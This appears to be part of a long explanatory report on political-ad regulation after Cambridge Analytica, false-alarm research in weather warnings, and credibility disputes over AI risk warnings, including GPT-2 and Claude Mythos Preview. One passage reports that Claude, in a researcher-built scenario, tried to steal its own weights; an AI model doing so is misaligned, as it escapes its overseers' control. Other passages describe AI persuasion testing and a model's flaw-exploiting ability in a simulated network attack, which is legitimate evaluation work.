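Google had announced its decision eleven months earlier. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) complained that the definition of political advertising was broad enough that it could cover an enormous range of issues. She added that nobody had reliable data on every local election in 27 countries, and that important guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

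Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) also objected to legal uncertainty, but more strongly to the limits on targeting, which it called a threat to "the principles of personalized advertising". Personalised advertising is Meta's main business, so the company had reason to resist a law that treats such advertising as dangerous.

The companies also had little revenue to lose by leaving. The European Commission estimated the whole EU market for online political advertising at just over €100 million in 2019. The fine for breaking the regulation can reach 6% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover, which for Google or Meta would be many times the value of that market.

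Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, called Google's withdrawal "an imprudent reaction to a flawed regulation" and agreed that the definition was too broad. Liberties and other groups warned in *Google's Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online* that citizens would see less varied political debate.

Politicians can still post for free, but a newcomer has few followers, so a candidate like Okafor probably loses more from the withdrawal than a well-known mayor does. Voters who would have agreed to targeted political advertisements can no longer get them from either company.

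### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It would probably not cover an advertisement that hardly affects anyone, even if its maker had sinister intentions, because the advertisement would be unlikely to cause significant harm.

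The act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence how people vote, even if nobody has shown that the systems work. The makers will have to assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign, are exempt. SCL/CA's Ripon would probably have been exempt when staff used it to plan door-to-door routes, but a chatbot built to win votes would not be.

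The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems meant to influence votes. The ban on manipulation stayed in force.

### Persuasion in AI developers' safety frameworks

Some AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In December 2023 OpenAI included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical, and promised not to release one that still rated high after safeguards. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their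 own interests. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The revised framework focused on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

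This reasoning is fairly sensible for ordinary changes of opinion, which mostly fade within months, and it does not imply that chatbots are unpersuasive. But an election result lasts for years, and rules on use only apply after a model is released. Under the old framework, a high persuasion score could have stopped a release.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

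Neither framework depends on the SCL/CA story. Researchers can test a model's persuasiveness directly. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the strongest combination of settings moved opinions by about 16 percentage points. That effect is large and a good reason to keep testing, but it is far short of an ability to convince almost anyone, and it concerned opinions on policy rather than harmful acts.

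### Bad rules or overdue ones

Andreas Jungherr, who worked on the experiment with alarmist and balanced articles, argued in *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation* (2024) that exaggerating dangers helps governments justify more control over online debate. He thought that anyone proposing a rule should have to show how the danger compares with the harm the rule itself would do. His main worry, that officials would decide which statements are true, does not apply to the EU's advertising regulation, which does not restrict the content of advertisements. But the loss of cheap advertising for small campaigns is the kind of harm he meant, and the Commission's account of SCL/CA was poor evidence that the regulation was worth that loss.

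Mobile Dev Memo's *Cambridge Analytica was a false panic. It’s time to move on* complained that critics of social media use a story about data misuse to start "a moral panic" about manipulated elections. The site covers mobile advertising, an industry that benefits from looser rules, but it is right to distinguish data misuse from election manipulation.

The opposing argument is that the law had fallen behind and the scandal finally made politicians act. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Reaction to online political ads regulation proposal* said that a "regulatory gap" threatened elections and cited Cambridge Analytica as proof. The firm is a bad example of successful manipulation, but the gap was real. In 2016 the public could not look up which political advertisements Facebook was showing or who had paid for them. Meta has kept a public library of political advertisements since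 2018, and the EU regulation legally requires this kind of disclosure.

Intentions also matter. ITPro thought the firm's tools had made hardly any difference, but added that "even the demand for such a service should frighten us". Likewise, under a 2019 EU rule, European political parties face penalties if they deliberately influence, or try to influence, European Parliament elections by taking advantage of a breach of data protection law, even if they gain no votes. The European Commission linked this rule to the SCL/CA case.

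### Which measures need the persuasion claim

| Measure | What has to be true | If targeted ads win very few votes |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy act | Businesses misuse personal data | Stands |
| Facebook's data restrictions | Outsiders can take data that users expect to be private | Stands, but the harm to researchers needs its own justification |
| EU penalties for parties that exploit data breaches | A party broke data law in order to influence an election | Stands |
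| EU labels and disclosure | Voters should know who is paying to reach them | Stands |
| EU consent rules for political targeting | People should control how campaigns use their data | Stands |
| Google's limits on targeting | Targeting makes voters trust advertisements less | Stands if voters really do dislike it |
| Twitter's ban | Paid political messages sway votes, or reach should be earned | Only the argument about earning reach survives |
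| AI Act's ban on manipulation | AI can distort decisions and cause serious harm | Stands, but rarely applies to such ads |
| AI Act's high-risk class for voting | AI could influence votes enough to justify the paperwork | Weaker for ads, stronger for chatbots |
| Developers' persuasion tests | AI models may become highly persuasive | Unaffected |

The EU's consent rules are the hardest to classify. The misuse of data is enough to justify their basic principle, that nobody should profile voters with data taken without permission. But the EU requires stricter consent for political advertisements than for commercial ones, and lawmakers defended this partly by pointing to manipulation. They could instead have argued that political and religious views are unusually sensitive and that people have been punished for holding them, which is true whether or not targeted advertising works.

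A sound rule is easier to attack when it rests on a false claim. A company that dislikes the EU's consent requirement can use the ICO's findings to argue that a sales pitch frightened lawmakers. Those findings would be much harder to use against California's act, because the Legislature cited only the misuse of data, which the ICO confirmed.

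## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

An exaggerated warning could also do harm years later if people remember it and ignore a true one. The best direct evidence comes from weather forecasting, where one agency issues thousands of warnings and everyone soon learns whether the storm came. Some studies find that people protect themselves less, and die more often, in places with many false alarms, but one of the largest found no such harm. How much trust a source should lose when the harm it warned of doesn't happen is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the source claimed.

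A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the predicted event, though it may have been justified at the time. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out false, which is about 75% for American tornado warnings. When people respond less to warnings after false alarms, researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, after Aesop's fable. The comparison is a little unfair to forecasters, because the boy knew his warnings were false when he gave them.

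### Tornado deaths

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter tested whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false. They allowed for other differences, such as the strength of the tornado and how early the warning came.

"False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" examines U.S. tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compares casualties with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The pattern held when the ratio was measured over different areas and periods. The paper also estimates that a fall in the national ratio during those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

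This study measured deaths, the outcome that matters most, but did not observe whether people ignored sirens. Areas where forecasters struggle to identify tornadoes may be dangerous for other reasons, such as storms that strike at night. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, an Alabama television meteorologist, who had "no doubt" that a high false-alarm ratio killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham were false, but that is barely above the national figure, so Birmingham is weak evidence for the effect.

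### Salting the roads

Testing whether false alarms themselves change behaviour requires controlling how many false alarms people receive. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) did this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, with 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, the student could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Most students received computer advice on whether to salt.

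The researchers set the aid to recommend salting when the chance of a freeze reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The best setting was 20%, because salting cost a fifth of the penalty. Lower settings produced more false alarms, and higher ones missed more freezes. The full results are in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, where the experiment first appeared. The costs in the table are averages calculated from the forecast probability of a freeze, so luck does not affect them.

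| Aid advised salting from | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students at the 10% setting, who got the most false alarms, trusted the forecasts least and followed the advice less than students at the 20% and 30% settings. The researchers assigned the settings at random, so the setting probably caused the difference. The result on costs is harder to interpret because the 10% setting also gave worse advice. Someone who always followed it would have paid $42.50 more per night than someone who always followed the advice at the 20% setting.

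The effect was also limited. Raising the setting from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve trust, obedience or costs. At 40%, students trusted the forecasts just as much but followed the advice no more often than people without an aid would have matched it by chance. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers called the effect moderate and described false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

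Stating the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing false alarms. When the 20% aid's advice included that probability, students followed the advice more and the average cost fell from $1,050 to $991 a night. The number probably made a night without ice easier to accept, since someone told of a 30% chance already expects no ice most of the time.

But a low probability can make a danger sound negligible. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was above 17%. Students told that the chance was between 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only the expected temperature. When LeClerc gave another group both a probability and a recommendation, they made this kind of mistake no more often than people who had neither. Anyone warning of an unlikely catastrophe therefore needs to explain why a small chance is worth acting on.

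Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar pattern in a simpler game, in which students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking the loss of 100 tokens. False alarms weakened students' response to flat recommendations to depart from the usual choice more than their response to stated probabilities. When the usual choice was right, flat recommendations worked better than probabilities did. Giving students both provided most of the benefits of each.

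### Two surveys with opposite results

A student risking play money faces a very different decision from a family choosing whether to go down to the basement. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) therefore telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 real weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done.

People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. According to the researchers' model, a ratio 10 percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any action by about 18%. It lowered the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by about 39%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

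People seemed unaware of how many warnings were false. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although more than half the warnings in most of these areas were false. Their ratings did not predict how they responded to warnings. People may become slower to respond without keeping count of false alarms, or the counties may have differed in some way that the researchers did not measure. Everyone in a county shared the same official false alarm ratio, so the evidence on its effect is closer to a sample of 17 counties than to one of 804 people. Only 11% of the households sampled gave an interview.

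*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people there said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This may be because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false ones and respond more often, so the result doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to shelter.

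Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the average in their counties was about 87%. They mostly reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% said they would also be more critical of that warning.

Chance alone would not easily explain the disagreement between the studies, but they measured different things. A rough calculation from the figures of Lim and colleagues suggests that a false alarm ratio 10 points higher lowers the odds of acting by at most 6%, compared with 18% in the telephone survey.

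| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Tornadoes in different areas | Deaths and injuries | Areas may differ in other ways |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Students assigned at random | Choices in a game | Nobody was in danger |
| Trainor and colleagues | People in 17 places | Actions in the past month or so | Few places, few replies |
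| Lim and colleagues | People across 12 states | Actions they remembered | Memory, and high ratios nearly everywhere |

People who sheltered late, or only thought about sheltering, may remember having sheltered. Trainor and colleagues reduced this problem by calling people soon after each event. The online surveys, run once in the summer of 2016, asked about past tornadoes. Surveys can't reach people who ignored a warning and died, but death counts include them.

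Where respondents lived may matter too. About 30% of the online respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. If people lose most of their responsiveness as the false alarm ratio rises from 40% to 70%, a survey of places mostly above 80% would not detect the drop. The telephone survey covered more varied parts of the country and was done before warnings sent directly to mobile phones were common.

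False alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to later warnings, but not as quickly as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In the hurricane field studies that LeClerc reviewed, most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again. Lim and colleagues advised forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it, though they did not recommend warning about every possible tornado.

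### When a warning is worth giving

Acting on warnings can be sensible even when most of them are false alarms. Suppose leaving home for the night costs a family £100, and being caught in a flood would cost them £10,000. If they leave whenever the chance of a flood is 2%, then over 100 nights they spend £10,000 on leaving. If they always stay, they can expect two floods, which cost £20,000. Leaving is the better policy, although 98 of the 100 warnings are false.

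More generally, if *C* is the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting prevents and *p* the probability of the event, acting is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

For this family, *C* / *L* is 1%, so a warning is right when the probability of a flood is just over 1%, even though about 99 in 100 such warnings will be false. If leaving would save only half of what they stand to lose, the threshold doubles to 2%. The rule counts every pound equally, so a family that a flood would ruin has reason to leave even below the threshold.

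Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares warnings that aren't followed by a disaster to fire insurance, which is not a waste of money just because the house never burns down. People are rarely as understanding toward someone who gives such a warning. If one is enough to embarrass the person who gave it, people will keep quiet until they are nearly certain, and by then it may be too late to act.

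People who hear the same warning may have different costs. Suppose a second family, higher up the hill, would also pay £100 to leave but would lose only £1,000 in a flood, so their threshold for leaving is a 10% chance of flooding. A siren that sounds at 2% is useful to the family by the river, but the family on the hill sensibly learn to ignore it. If the chance is 30% one night, they should leave, but they can't tell that from the siren because it sounds the same as it does at 2%.

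Forecasters could wait for a higher probability before sounding the siren. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modifies the standard rule to allow for people who stop complying after too many false alarms. In its model, a higher threshold can save more in total because more people respond to the remaining warnings. But a higher threshold also leaves the riverside family without warnings they need, and it brought no significant benefit in the road-salting experiment. Telling everyone the probability is usually better because each family can then apply its own threshold.

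Even when a warning includes a probability, listeners may ignore it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong. The boy protests that he never said there was a wolf. One day without a wolf is no evidence against him, since he expected 19 such days in every 20. But the villagers need some way to tell whether a boy who says "5%" has reason to suspect a wolf or is just lonely.

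### How much trust a source should lose

A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives a hundred warnings at 10% each, about ten should come true. A listener who can't check hundreds of warnings can still work out how much a few should change her view of the source.

Suppose a woman thinks a source is equally likely to be good or poor. A good source's warnings come true 10% of the time and a poor one's 1%. She hears ten warnings and nothing happens. Imagine 1,000 good sources and 1,000 poor ones, each giving ten unrelated warnings:

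- The chance that all ten of a good source's warnings are uneventful is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. That describes 349 of the good sources.
- For a poor source it is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90%. That describes 904 of the poor ones.
- So 1,253 sources have this record, and 349 of them are good.

Her trust should fall from 50% to about 28%. She has good reason to be more doubtful, but not to stop listening.

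Now suppose the source makes statements of fact, and that good sources are wrong 10% of the time and poor ones 60%. If 1,000 good and 1,000 poor sources each made one statement, 100 good ones and 600 poor ones would be wrong. A listener who finds that the source's statement was false should therefore put the chance that it is a good source at 100 out of 700, or about 14%. On these assumptions, one false statement lowers her trust as much as 19 uneventful warnings.

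| What she learns, starting from 50% | Her trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| One uneventful warning | 48% |
| Ten uneventful warnings | 28% |
| Ten warnings, one of which came true | 81% |
| Fifty uneventful warnings | Under 1% |
| One false statement of fact | 14% |
| One false statement and one true one | 27% |

The percentages are invented, and different ones would give different results, but the reason for the contrast applies generally. Good and poor sources both give many warnings that come to nothing, so one more is weak evidence of which kind she is dealing with. A good source seldom gets a plain fact wrong, so a factual error is stronger evidence that the source is poor.

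A long series of false alarms counts against the people who raised them even if they gave each event a low probability, as the row for fifty warnings shows. This holds only if the warnings are about separate events. If ten commentators read one another's articles and then predict trouble at the same election, their predictions count as roughly one warning.

A source's track record is much less useful for judging its warnings about very rare disasters. If a good source's warnings came true 1% of the time and a poor one's 0.1%, a listener who was 50% confident that a source was good would still be about 48% confident after ten warnings with no disaster. She would learn more by examining the source's reasoning, or its record on smaller questions that are settled sooner.

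How much trust a source should lose after a failed prediction depends as much on how confident the prediction was as on its subject. Suppose "almost certain" predictions fail 10% of the time when they come from a good source and 60% of the time when they come from a poor one. A listener who starts out 50% sure that a source is good should be only 14% sure after one such failure, the same drop as after a false statement. People who promised an "Armageddon" in the 2024 elections should therefore lose more credibility than those who said that AI fakes might decide a close race. A warning with no probability or date avoids this loss of credibility because nobody can show that it failed, but for the same reason it should earn little trust.

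### The claim about Cambridge Analytica

The claim that Cambridge Analytica had a working tool of mass persuasion was presented as fact, not as a warning that such a tool had, say, a 5% chance of existing. Nix told audiences what his firm could already do, and journalists engaged in criti-hype told readers that it had already done it. The cost and loss rule does not excuse them, because it can justify investigating a frightening possibility that is probably false, but not reporting it as fact.

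In 2017, someone could have justifiably warned, from the same evidence, that a firm with apparently stolen data was selling personality-based propaganda. They could have added that nobody had shown it worked, and that regulators should find out because the harm would be serious if it did. Later research would not have proved this warning wrong. A few early sceptics came close to giving it.

Listeners should also count what the critics got right, since many of those who overstated the firm's power were right about the misuse of data. In the example above, one confirmed statement raises the woman's trust from 14% back to 27%. She might reasonably judge a reporter separately on each subject, trusting them on contracts and leaked documents but not on voter psychology.

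After a false alarm, people often lose trust in sources that didn't raise it. A reader who remembers that "the experts" were wrong about Cambridge Analytica may discount a computer scientist who never mentioned it, or who doubted the story from the start. People who warn about AI are now accused of crying wolf, sometimes for things that others said.

The weather studies are only a rough guide to how large this effect is for warnings about technology. A family hears tornado warnings from one agency for years and sees what follows each one. Warnings about technology come from many people with different interests, concern events that may happen once or never, and can take years to prove right or wrong. No experiment seems to have tested whether learning that the Cambridge Analytica story was exaggerated makes people pay less attention to the next warning about technology.

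Mackie advises agencies to explain why a false alarm happened, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as readily to the next warning. The telephone survey gives some support to the idea that reasons matter. In it, 41% of respondents defined a false alarm as a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35% defined it as a warning without good cause. Some of the second group thought forecasters had lied to them. A newspaper that overstated the firm's power could similarly tell its readers which part of the story was wrong and how the mistake happened.

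### When a warning prevents the disaster

A warning can look false because people acted on it. If an engineer predicts a flood and a town builds a barrier that holds the river back, some residents will call the engineer an alarmist.

The best-known example is the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the fault. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

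The Y2K fault was real. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. Some errors escaped the repairs, including one in Sheffield that gave pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It is harder to say how bad things would have been if nobody had acted. Some countries that spent much less on repairs also had few serious problems, which suggests the most frightening forecasts were exaggerated. But those countries often relied less on computers, and they benefited from corrected software that others had paid for.

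People whose warnings were wrong can also claim that precautions prevented the disaster. An investigator can test that claim by looking for places that ignored the warning, faults that engineers found in time, and smaller failures where the precautions were incomplete. The claim is weak if the places that did nothing fared just as well and nobody can point to a fault that would have caused the disaster.

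People who warned in 2018 that future campaigns might exploit personal data can fairly ask how much of this the later restrictions on data prevented. That defence does not work for the claim that Cambridge Analytica decided the 2016 votes, because those votes were already over and no later precaution could have changed how many people the firm had persuaded.

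## The dispute over credibility in AI risk debates

Critics of AI risk warnings often say that the people who give them have cried wolf. Some mean that AI would have caused a disaster by now if the warnings were right. Others mean that AI companies frighten the public on purpose, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Both complaints have some merit. But the critics have identified few specific predictions of catastrophe that failed, public concern about AI is high, and in 2026 outsiders confirmed a good part of one company's alarming claims about its own model.

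### The charge

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, moderated a panel on AI at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024. He said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the panel, said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. This is poor history, because there is little sign that experts thought so of either trains or electricity. Victorian doctors did worry that railway travel could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several deaths.

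David Sacks, an investor then advising the White House on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He disputed the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He argued that several companies with similar scores were overtaking one another and that models were specialising in different things. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

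Sacks had good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead of its rivals by August 2025. But people who predict a take-off generally expect it to start once AI can do most AI research itself, which it could not do then. His evidence therefore counted much more against predictions of a take-off by 2025 than against predictions of a later one.

The complaint that AI companies stoke fear deliberately comes from Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but he argues that AI executives talk about enormous future dangers, which make present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, but none of them paused. Six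 months later Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. She then pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

These events are consistent with a strategy, but also with a simpler explanation, that each company was worried and none wanted to stop alone. Kayser-Bril has no document showing a plan, and he thinks executives are more likely to have noticed that the message worked than to have met in secret. Many of the people who signed the 2023 warnings were academics with no AI product to sell. Warning of catastrophe is also an odd way to sell a product. As Kayser-Bril points out, the nuclear industry always played down that risk. When Thomas Edison frightened the public about electricity in the 1880s, he was warning about the alternating current that his competitor sold.

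Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", and some papers that defined dangerous AI by whether it was conscious. The criticism of those papers is fair, but the review covered only work listed in two academic databases, and much technical AI safety research appears as preprints or company reports. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* blames the competition for attention, since frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones.

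### Who mentions Cambridge Analytica

Few people on either side of this dispute seem to mention Cambridge Analytica. The clearest example of someone who does is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, in her April 2023 Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that blaming the firm for Brexit and Trump "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt makes the same criti-hype argument about OpenAI, saying that alarm about an all-powerful AI attracts investors and staff.

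Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, from the same week, draws a different lesson. After the scandal, many people demanded that Facebook protect users' data better, which left Facebook in control of it. The article warns that rules prompted by fear of AI could similarly give a few large companies control of the technology.

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, responded to the scandal in March 2018 by urging others in his field not to help Facebook. He said the company was profiling two billion people and running experiments in manipulating behaviour, and that it "really scares me". He worried mainly about what Facebook could do with better AI, so the later findings about SCL/CA do not refute him.

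Weiss-Blatt also caught a real exaggeration. Tristan Harris, who had appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and Aza Raskin said in their lecture *The AI Dilemma* that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* showed that only 162 people had answered the relevant question, that 81 of them gave 10% or more, and that some were students. The question covered permanent "disempowerment" as well as extinction.

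Harris and Raskin had the proportion right, since 81 is half of 162, but they greatly overstated how many researchers it was based on. Only 17% of the people invited took the survey. This is a reason to trust the lecture less, but not to conclude that researchers are unworried.

### Looking for a failed prediction

After Roose's remark, an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false. Nobody supplied one that met the advocate's admittedly strict standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic, so the search was limited. But several critics who had accused others of crying wolf had cited no failed predictions and mostly pointed to demands for regulation. The March 2023 open letter, for example, called for a six-month pause but gave no date for a disaster.

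A precaution can be sensible even when the disaster is unlikely, as with flood warnings. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* uses this principle to answer a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday".

The same advocate conceded that some of the demands were badly judged. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ operations, a class it thought could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Llama 2, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, was above that threshold. A reader who saw Llama 2 in that class could reasonably wonder what the existential-risk label meant, although The Future Society had not predicted that the model would kill anyone.

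Some sympathisers also exaggerated. A popular Twitter account said that Anthropic had caught its model Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The post left out that researchers had set up the situation to see what Claude would do.

Few predictions about AI risk have failed, partly because few include a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person to predict that AI will kill everyone, has repeatedly declined to say when, so listeners have no track record to judge him by. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, took more of a risk in 2023 by saying that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, though nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

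In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, worried that warnings about dangerous AI had won public support too early. If such AI was more than ten years away, he wrote, the alarm of 2023 might look "a bit silly" by 2028, just as the real danger was approaching. Politicians who had taken the warnings seriously would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again. He advised people to say plainly that they did not know when dangerous AI would come, and to work with researchers who study AI's present harms.

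Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would dismiss the earlier warnings. As of late 2026, their prediction looks closer to the truth, although it is not yet 2028.

### GPT-2

Critics often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but held back the full version. People often say that the company called it "too dangerous to release", but that phrase is not in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI wrote that people might use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse, but it did not mention extinction. It called its decision to withhold the full version an "experiment", said it was "not sure that it is the right decision", and accepted that other researchers could build the same model.

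OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November 2019, by which time others had published bigger models. OpenAI then reported several findings:

- It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".
- In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version. Holding back the last version had therefore prevented little.
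- Researchers on extremism showed that they could adapt the model to write propaganda, including for white supremacists and jihadists.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought was too few to rely on.

The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm in the sense used for tornado warnings, because the misuse did not follow. But OpenAI had stated its uncertainty, and its precaution delayed one model by nine months. According to OpenAI, the company Hugging Face also decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and university researchers held back the largest versions of a similar one. People later used better models for spam and fakes, but these did not have the effect on the 2024 elections that many expected.

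A better objection concerned how OpenAI gave the warning. EFF, a digital rights group, took no side on whether the company should have withheld GPT-2, but warned of the risk of hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI's staff had also hand-picked the sample texts in the announcement, as they admitted in a footnote. Readers had to judge a worrying claim from examples chosen by the people making it, much like the audiences at Alexander Nix's talks. Unlike Nix, OpenAI had no language model on sale at the time, but it did gain publicity, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

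### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a more direct interest in its warning of 7 April 2026, when it announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

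Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compared the company to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc.", but added that people who tell the fable tend to forget that the wolf did come.

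Sceptics' two main objections were that outsiders could not check the claims and that the ability was not new. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted someone who said the model "smells overhyped to me" for the first reason. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* made the second objection, pointing out that Anthropic had credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 flaws. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on one standard test and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, an improvement that Newport did not see as a new kind of danger.

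The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

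*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, checked all the public evidence the group could find. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, which Anthropic had announced together.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into a single index and plotted the scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the disagreement arose because several of the older tests were too easy to separate the best models, and because some people had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

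The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search, and a much harder search would find more flaws even with an old tool. The best counter-example was curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already examined. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

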